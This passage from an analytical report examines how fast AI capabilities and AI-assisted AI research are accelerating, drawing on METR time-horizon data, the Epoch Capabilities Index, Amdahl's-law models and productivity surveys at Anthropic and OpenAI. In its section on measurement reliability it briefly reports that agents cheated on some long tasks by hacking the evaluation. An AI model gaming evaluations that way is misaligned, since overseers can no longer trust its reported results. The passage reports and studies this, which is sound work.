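The extrapolation also assumes that software tasks are representative of other cognitive work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this on other kinds of task, including self-driving and using computer software. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

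If AI improves at the same rate in every kind of work, a weaker area only delays human-level AGI. An ability whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than the one for software is 6.6 doublings behind, or 29 months at the fast rate and 47 at the slow one. If an ability improves more slowly than software, it falls further behind every year, and the software trend can't be used to predict when human-level AGI will arrive.

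Most real work also can't be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved on both at similar rates. This moderately supports the extrapolation, although even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

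METR's newest tests move further away from software tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented them in November as an update on the abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks than before, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

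One likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm.

The gap looks even larger in data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. An extrapolation of METR's measure put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If the 80% horizon was 12 minutes in October 2026, it would have to double 9.7 times to reach a work-month. That would happen in April 2030 at the fast rate and June 2032 at the slow one, roughly two to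 three years later than in the table. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which is a reason to doubt the fast rate for this kind of work.

Naam considers the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks people give an AI have no solution, or depend on information it can't get, it will never reach 80% at any task length, however able it is. Another of OpenAI's figures suggests that this is part of the explanation. In October, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the 50% horizon was probably between two and three hours. That is at least ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. Task length evidently explains less of the failure in real work than in METR's tests,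 and the 12-minute figure probably makes the agents look weaker than they are. Even so, two to three hours is far below the 50% horizon of 16 hours that METR's tasks had indicated six months earlier.

### How reliable the measurements are

METR knows least about the longest tasks, which matter most for extrapolation. In January 2026 the task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of all tasks have no valid human timing.

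The best models can also do nearly all the tasks in the set, which makes it hard to tell them apart. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The top is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or 16 months of progress at the fast rate. The worked example's starting point of 16 hours is also rough, because it is at the limit of what METR considers measurable.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents cheated in some of their seemingly successful runs on long tasks, for instance by hacking the evaluation. METR still concluded that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. In one test, the agents recreated complex programs without seeing the original code.

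The choice of tasks also affects the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that the original set contained only 14 tasks of that length. When METR changed the set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lowering the estimates for early models and raising them for later ones makes the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the difference between the two rates comes from the change in tasks.

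The time a task takes a human also isn't always a good guide to how difficult it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs. Difficulty rose steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

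This could explain some of the speed-up since 2023, because GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and its successors had to cross the easy stretch. It can't explain all of it, because horizons kept doubling every 3.7 months after that stretch. They rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months.

The doubling time has held up well when others have reanalysed the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, for people's failed attempts and for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a plausible systematic error in the timings would multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled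 people, a possible bias that has not been tested and could change the doubling time.

A more basic objection is that successive doublings may not be equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. Benchmarks can rank models, but they can't establish how much better one is than another. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two may be a small improvement in ability and doubling it from one month to two a large one, or the reverse. An extrapolation in hours can still hold, because it only requires the horizon to keep doubling. But if the doublings aren't equal gains in ability, there is less reason to expect each one to take as long as the last.

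Past data can't show whether the trend will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but an S-curve looks like an exponential until it starts to bend, so the good fit doesn't rule one out. Spending on computing power was also growing quickly during this period, and slower growth in spending would probably lengthen the doubling time.

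### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the same family of statistical methods as the time horizon. Each model gets an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen to best predict the models' results. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models link their tests. Nguyen and Fithian explain that Epoch can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the scale to anything external, such as how long tasks take humans, but that this makes a score harder to interpret.

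The ECI shows a similar acceleration. The best models' scores have risen roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as before, and METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half its long-run value. The speed-up is therefore unlikely to come only from METR's choice of tasks. The two measures could still share a bias, because both depend heavily on tests with checkable answers, and AI companies work hard on the skills those tests measure.

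Progress may have accelerated again since then. METR has charted Anthropic's models on a related index, the AECI, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart several ways. A line that becomes 1.63 times as steep with the Mythos models fits quite well. This is weak evidence, because it is a forum user's reading of a few points and Anthropic let METR publish almost none of the underlying data.

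No ECI score corresponds to human-level AGI, so extending the index's curve gives future scores but not a date for human-level AGI. Forecasters who want a date first convert the score into a time horizon, as in the 26.7-hour figure that Naam criticises. They then have to choose what task length counts as human-level.

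## How AI that is worse than researchers can still speed up research

The measured trends show how fast AI has been improving, but not how much AI itself contributed to that improvement. The causal reading holds only if AI speeds up its own development while it is still worse than the people developing it. This is plausible because much research doesn't require a laboratory's best scientist, which is why laboratories have always employed students and technicians who are worse scientists than the person in charge.

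AI that does worse work than researchers can still speed up research if it costs little enough. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) assumes that a laboratory gives a task to a machine whenever the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. An AI that works at a tenth of a researcher's rate but costs a hundredth as much per hour gets ten times as much done per dollar. It can also work all night, and many copies can run at once.

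*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent was useful even though nearly all its attempts failed. Karpathy set the agent to improve a program that trains a small language model. Over about two days, it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the training time needed to reach the level of GPT-2 by about 11%, and Karpathy had missed all of them when tuning the program by hand. Each trial took about five minutes and produced a score, so each failure wasted little time.

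Weak AI can also help by giving people ideas. In one case described in *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on computer systems research, the AI's suggestions helped people design a better algorithm. The paper also reports that AI tools take over tedious programming and some debugging, which leaves people more time to choose problems and design solutions. It compares the tools to an almost unlimited supply of assistants who, like junior researchers, do best with clear instructions.

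### Why weak systems come first

In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that weak AI would change the pace of events well before strong AI arrived. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will use that one too, because developers try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage. He expected the same in AI research, with AI that is mediocre at improving AI coming before AI that is great at it. He called this a "slow takeoff", a confusing name for a view in which AI has large effects before the strongest systems exist.

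Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas developers do select AI for usefulness. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, arguing that a tiny change in design can make a huge difference to the result. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones and runs away if each leads to 1.001. Mediocre AI might likewise precede great AI by only a few days.

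Christiano has been right about the order of events so far. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, an early set of interviews with AI researchers, describes coding assistants already helping software engineers when AI had not yet surpassed experts on eight-hour AI research coding tasks. But weak AI can come years before strong AI and still not help much. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect some speed-up, but how much depends on how researchers use the help.

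### The stages researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected AI to begin by helping with programming and gradually become more independent. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages:

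1. **Faster research.** AI tools multiply researchers' productivity, but people still have to oversee the work. One researcher at an AI company expected tools that would make coding five times faster.
2. **Shared work.** AI handles parts of a research project by itself while people set the direction.
3. **A closed loop.** AI carries out complete cycles of research. One professor expected that people would then be the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them.

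The researcher who expected a fivefold gain in the first stage expected a threefold to fivefold gain in the second. At least for that researcher, the two stages differed in who did the work rather than in how fast it went.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would become explosive, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

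These counts don't show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found people partly through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and partly through recommendations. They invited 182, and most didn't take part. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a similar split among observers. Some think AI's growing role in AI companies shows full automation is on the way, while others consider it a mundane extension of existing software tools. Even a mundane tool can speed up research, so the first stage doesn't depend on who is right about the third.

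### The gain from automating part of the work

Before the loop closes, AI does only part of the work, which limits the gain. Say that a project takes 100 days and AI makes a share f of the work s times faster. The rest of the work still takes 100 × (1 − f) days, and the faster part takes 100 × f/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI makes half the work in a 100-day project ten times faster, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the remaining work would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5.

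Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when many processors share part of the job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to people working with AI, where the part that stays slow is making new decisions that need human judgment.

Amdahl's law makes it risky to judge AI's usefulness by its best ability. In the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a commenter argues that a chain can't be as strong as its strongest link, and suggests defining milestones by AI's weakest relevant ability. A "superhuman coder" would then have to beat research engineers at every engineering task. Such a system would speed up all the engineering, but how much it sped up research would still depend on how much of the work is engineering.

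### Whether people can move to the other tasks

The formula assumes that people can spend the time they save on the work that AI can't do. Imagine a team of ten in which eight write code and two choose which experiments to run, and AI makes coding ten times faster. If everyone can do both jobs, about five of the coders switch to choosing experiments, and the team completes 3.6 times as many projects. If the coders can't choose experiments, the other two still choose them at the old rate, so the team completes no more projects than before, although the company can save money by employing fewer coders.

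The formula also assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in the same proportions. In practice, a team with almost free code might run more experiments and choose them less carefully. Economists describe this flexibility with an elasticity of substitution. It is 0 when extra work of one kind can't make up for a lack of another, and it rises as substitution gets easier. If b is 1 minus the elasticity, and f is the share of research spending that goes on the tasks AI speeds up, Jones's model gives:

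speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s^b)^(1/b)

With an elasticity of 0, b is 1 and this formula reduces to the simpler one. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of fields of science and technology that imply an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field. Those estimates come from variation in the people on research teams, not in their machines, so they are only a rough guide to AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61 for AI research.

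| Elasticity | Half the work, 10 times faster | 80% of the work, 10 times faster | 80% of the work, done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 (Jones's median field) | 2.3 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 0.61 (Tadepalli) | 2.5 | 5.2 | 62 |

The ceilings in the last column differ enormously, but they apply only to AI that does its share of the work instantly and at no cost, and such AI is not weak. With a tenfold gain on each task, the elasticity matters much less than the share of work that AI speeds up.

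Extending AI to more tasks can also stop helping. A company has a limited number of chips to run its AI on, so each extra task leaves less computing power for the others. In Tadepalli's model, researchers go back to doing automated tasks themselves once the AI has too little computing power for each one. If the chips supply as much labour as the human researchers, this happens when AI can do half the tasks. From then on, research goes twice as fast as with people alone, no matter how many more tasks AI learns to do.

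### The cost of using weak AI

The tenfold gain in these examples has to account for the time people spend managing the AI. Liang divides this effort into explaining what to do, checking the results, correcting errors and splitting the work into pieces the AI can handle.

Suppose a task takes a researcher 60 minutes. Explaining it to an AI takes 3 minutes and checking the answer takes 10, and if the answer is wrong, the researcher does the task by hand. If the AI succeeds half the time, the task takes an average of 13 + 0.5 × 60 = 43 minutes, which is 1.4 times faster. With a 90% success rate, the average is 19 minutes, or 3.2 times faster. Even an AI that never failed would make the task only 4.6 times faster, because the researcher would still spend 13 minutes explaining and checking. Below a success rate of about 22%, using the AI would slow the researcher down on average.

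This lost time greatly reduces the gain for research as a whole. If AI speeds up 80% of the work by 1.4 times instead of ten, the overall speed-up is 1.3 times instead of 3.6. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the researcher notices every error, and a missed error can spoil weeks of later work.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. Liang calculates that an AI with a 99% chance of getting each step right has only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 0.6%. A person would have to check the 99% system every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error between checks below 20%. A system that is 99.9% reliable at each step could go 223 steps between checks.

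The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, although an AI can often find and fix its own mistakes. Liang's simulations include some self-correction. In one comparison, where 30% of the decisions were new to the AI, a more capable agent that caught most of its own errors reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. But doubling the amount of work still doubled the human effort. That follows from Liang's assumptions, which could fail to hold for real systems if automatic tests replaced human checking and the AI learned what people wanted as it worked. Checking takes the least effort in work like Karpathy's, where a program scores every attempt, and the most where only an expert can recognise a good result.

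### Why many copies are not one strong researcher

A company that can't get a better AI assistant can run more copies of the one it has. In the standard economic model of research, this works as well as hiring better people, because the model adds all research effort into a single total. Tadepalli points out that this implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

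Copies also tend to repeat each other's work. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* observes that two copies of a paper describing the same algorithm are no more valuable than one. Extra researchers, human or AI, speed up research only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

Cunningham and Shetty compare AI that is worse than researchers to a robot that picks apples more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high branches. The robot soon clears the low branches, and a second robot of the same height adds little. They estimate that as of March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but running it twice wouldn't double the improvement. On this model, each new generation of AI gives a one-time jump in progress,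 and then people have to do the rest until a more capable AI arrives.

A series of jumps can still raise the average pace. If a new generation of AI came out every four months and contributed one month of progress, research would advance five months in every four, or 1.25 times the old pace. Cunningham and Shetty's model covers only what AI does by itself, so any help AI gives human researchers would add to this speedup.

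### From faster research to faster progress

AI progress speeds up less than AI research does, because part of the progress comes from more computing power. If half comes from better methods and half from computing power, and AI doubles the output of research, only the first half goes faster:

progress uplift = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5

Attributing half of the growth in effective compute to algorithmic efficiency is a reasonable approximation. Based on rough growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, efficiency accounts for 45% of the doublings, or 58% if it rises sixfold a year instead of threefold.

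A large speedup on research tasks can therefore lead to a much smaller speedup in AI progress. If AI makes half of research work ten times faster, research output grows 1.8 times as fast under the strict formula, and AI progress is only 1.4 times as fast. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the figures are 3.6 and 2.3. If it does that 80% instantly, they are 5 and 3.

Even these figures depend on the assumption that doubling research output doubles the rate at which methods improve. Tadepalli's model allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, in which case doubling output would less than double that rate. If it multiplied the rate by 1.5, the progress uplift would be 1.25. Researchers have several ways of estimating how large the uplift has actually been.

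### How many years this saves

A constant progress uplift of 1.5 turns ten years of work at today's pace into 10 / 1.5 = 6.7 years. But the uplift should grow as AI improves. If it starts at 1.2 and doubles every two years, the work done after T years, measured in years at today's pace, is:

work done = 1.2 × (2 / ln 2) × (2^(T/2) − 1)

Setting this equal to 10 gives a T of about 3.9 years, by which time the uplift has reached 4.7. If half of progress comes from computing power, an uplift of 4.7 requires 8.3 times today's research output. Under the strict formula, that is possible only if AI speeds up at least 88% of the work. The table therefore includes a case in which AI never helps with more than 80% of the work, which limits the uplift to 3.

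| Progress uplift | Ten years of work takes | Sixty years of work takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 60 years |
| Constant 1.5 | 6.7 years | 40 years |
| From 1.2, doubling every two years up to 3 | 4.2 years | 21 years |
| From 1.2, doubling every two years without limit | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

If ten years of work remain, the limit adds only about four months, because most of the work is done by the time the uplift reaches 3. If sixty years remain, it adds more than twelve years. So people who think human-level AGI is fairly close can expect AI to save a lot of time without believing that it will ever do nearly all of research, while those who think AGI is far off need much stronger assumptions to reach a short timeline.

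The table treats today's pace as the pace without AI's help. If today's pace already includes an uplift of 1.2, an uplift of 1.5 is only 1.25 times as fast as now, and the ten years of work takes 8 years instead of 6.7. With unlimited doubling, it takes 4.3 years instead of 3.9.

None of these savings requires self-sustaining acceleration. The uplift could grow because companies keep adding chips and researchers, build better models and get more help from them. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly accepts that AI is making AI research much easier but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. If the uplift grew for only two years and then stayed at 2.4, ten years of work would still take 4.7 years.

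## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

How much time AI will save depends partly on how large the progress uplift is today. Nobody can measure that directly, because it would take a second copy of an AI company doing the same research without AI. Researchers have instead timed people at work, asked them how much more they get done, counted the code AI agents write and the hours they work, and tracked how fast the models improve. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a 52-fold speed-up. AI improved greatly between those two measurements, which were also of very different things.

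### Timing people with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did real tasks on open-source software they already knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them faster. In a later survey report, METR (2026) says they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by an average of 40 percentage points.

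The slowdown is now out of date. When it was measured, Anthropic had only just released an early version of Claude Code, the program in which its model Claude writes and runs code by itself. People who know a project well also have less to gain from help. The misjudgement matters more today, because several later figures are based on people's impressions of their own work.

In February, METR (2026) explained why it was changing the design of a second trial it ran in late 2025. Developers were withholding tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the remaining tasks were ones where AI helped less. Many were also running several agents at once, so time per task no longer measured how much a person got done. Suppose a developer who needs an hour for each task by hand gives three tasks to three agents, and all three finish after two hours. Each task has taken twice as long, but the developer has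 done three hours' work in two.

Both problems tend to make AI look less useful than it is. They are likely to get worse as AI improves, because people will give up more by working without it.

### Asking people how much they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and separately how AI changed the value of what they produced. By the median estimates, AI made them 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value.

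If AI changes what people choose to do, it can speed up their work much more than it raises the work's value. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI halves the time the usual work takes. The researcher spends the 20 hours saved on extras, such as interactive dashboards for looking at data, which take a tenth of the time with AI. The extras would have taken 200 hours by hand, but each of those hours is worth only a tenth as much as an hour of the usual work. The week's output would have taken 240 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a sixfold speed-up. But the output is worth only as much as 60 hours of the usual work done without AI, or 1.5 times as much as before.

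Even the answers about value are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and heavy users of AI may have been more willing to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value.

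The survey also asked about past and future gains in value. The median respondent estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with a trial that found a slowdown at about the same time, though the two involved different people and tasks.

### What the AI companies report

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its products and systems before February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude's share rose to over 90% in September, and daily code per engineer rose to over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter.

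Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. If research output followed code volume, the later figure would implausibly mean that Anthropic's engineers became more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next (assuming the two figures count code in roughly the same way). Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic lists them among the things that wouldn't have happened without AI. People also still have to review code, and Anthropic found that their reviews had become a new bottleneck.

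In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should keep extra low-value work from inflating the estimate much. Anthropic still thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Its earlier surveys had fewer than 20 people each and were much weaker evidence. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey used there for its small sample, its framing and its coarse choice of answers. The larger March sample addresses the first criticism, but it doesn't make people any better at judging how much they would have produced without AI.

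Anthropic also gives every new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster, so AI is now far better than people at this task.

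The 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Anthropic points out. Code that a company already uses for expensive training runs leaves much less, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. Someone had also set the goal and the scoring in advance, as in Karpathy's experiment.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much of AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. By the formula for partial automation, doing 26% of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times faster. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the total gain could be larger, but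 it can't be calculated from the 26% alone.

OpenAI published comparable figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the company would be getting about four times as much done as its staff could alone. But agents also spend time on failed attempts, and their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had only reached 46% by October, up from 23% in March. Agent time also rises whenever a company runs more agents, whether or not the extra ones achieve much. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, daily spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile of use doubled in the five weeks to mid-August, reaching $7,500.

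The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A project that needs both still needs people for much of the serving code, so an average success rate is a poor guide to how much sooner the project will finish.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's latest study measured how fast Anthropic's models improved instead of how fast people worked. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the study but did not pay it.

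The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate came together roughly as follows:

1. METR took the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic included models it had not released.
2. It placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day when most Anthropic employees got access to them.
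3. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one.
4. It weighed this result against the interviews and internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.
5. It judged how much of the increase was due to AI, and settled on roughly 80%.

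A single jump in AI progress brings future models forward once, by a fixed amount, while a lasting faster pace brings them forward by more each year. At double the old rate, for example, a year brings as much improvement as two years did before. In the newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump with Mythos and no change in pace afterwards. He thinks the later, unreleased models rule this out.

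The estimate of 1.9 is much less certain than the headlines suggested. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

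Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was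 probably the biggest factor.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out redactions that mattered to those conclusions. Anthropic's redactions included METR's reasons for thinking that AI now drives most of the acceleration, so outsiders can examine METR's estimate of the pace much better than its explanation.

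Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The choice of published evidence can affect how large the speed-up looks. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, provided that AI is the likely cause. METR's *Review of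 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How critics answered

The most direct challenge came from a pseudonymous blogger in a November comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread. The doubling of the ECI's growth rate in 2024 came from OpenAI, which was then introducing reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar factor until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at a different time, and the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. On this view, Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later and got the same benefit.

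This fits METR's lower estimate for all developers, and METR thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the pace stayed high. METR credits AI, but OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, when agents were too weak to help much. Anthropic's record alone can't settle the question. If AI assistance is now the main cause, OpenAI's rate of improvement should rise a second time, because its researchers use agents heavily too.

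Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helps but thinks that METR gives it too much credit. Faster growth in training compute isn't the only way chips could have contributed, because researchers also use computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli borrows a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of improvement in methods is proportional to:

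labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them K times as much computing power. Methods then improve K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI's labour accounts for 55% of this speedup and the added chips for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. One of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that extra chips would have been useful.

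The calculation assumes that computing power costs the same per unit at any quantity. If it gets more expensive as the company buys more, the company will add less of it, and AI will account for more of the 80%. But for AI to account for all of it, Tadepalli calculates that the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of computing power. METR says it ruled out training compute, but that doesn't address this objection.

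dprkay accepts that the pace is now about double, but thinks this is recent and that the acceleration for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5. The same comment raises the possibility that the pattern is partly noise that happens to match what people already expected. Expectations were actually lower. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. That makes it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one, though it doesn't reduce the noise in the scores.

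### What the figures imply for progress uplift

The reported gains in productivity seem to conflict less with METR's estimate after two conversions. The first uses Greenblatt's formula to find how much extra labour speeds up improvement in methods if research compute stays the same. The second assumes, as before, that methods account for half of AI progress, and gives the effect on progress as a whole. Another figure to convert comes from an informal October 2026 poll of Anthropic staff, who voted with emoji in a chat. On average, they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

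| Reported gain | Labour | Improvement in methods | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic's March poll | 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's October poll | 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

A twelvefold gain in individual productivity would therefore make AI progress about 2.5 times as fast. If staff overestimated their gain by a factor of two, progress would be 1.8 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. The calculation doesn't account for new improvements getting harder to find, which would lower all three results.

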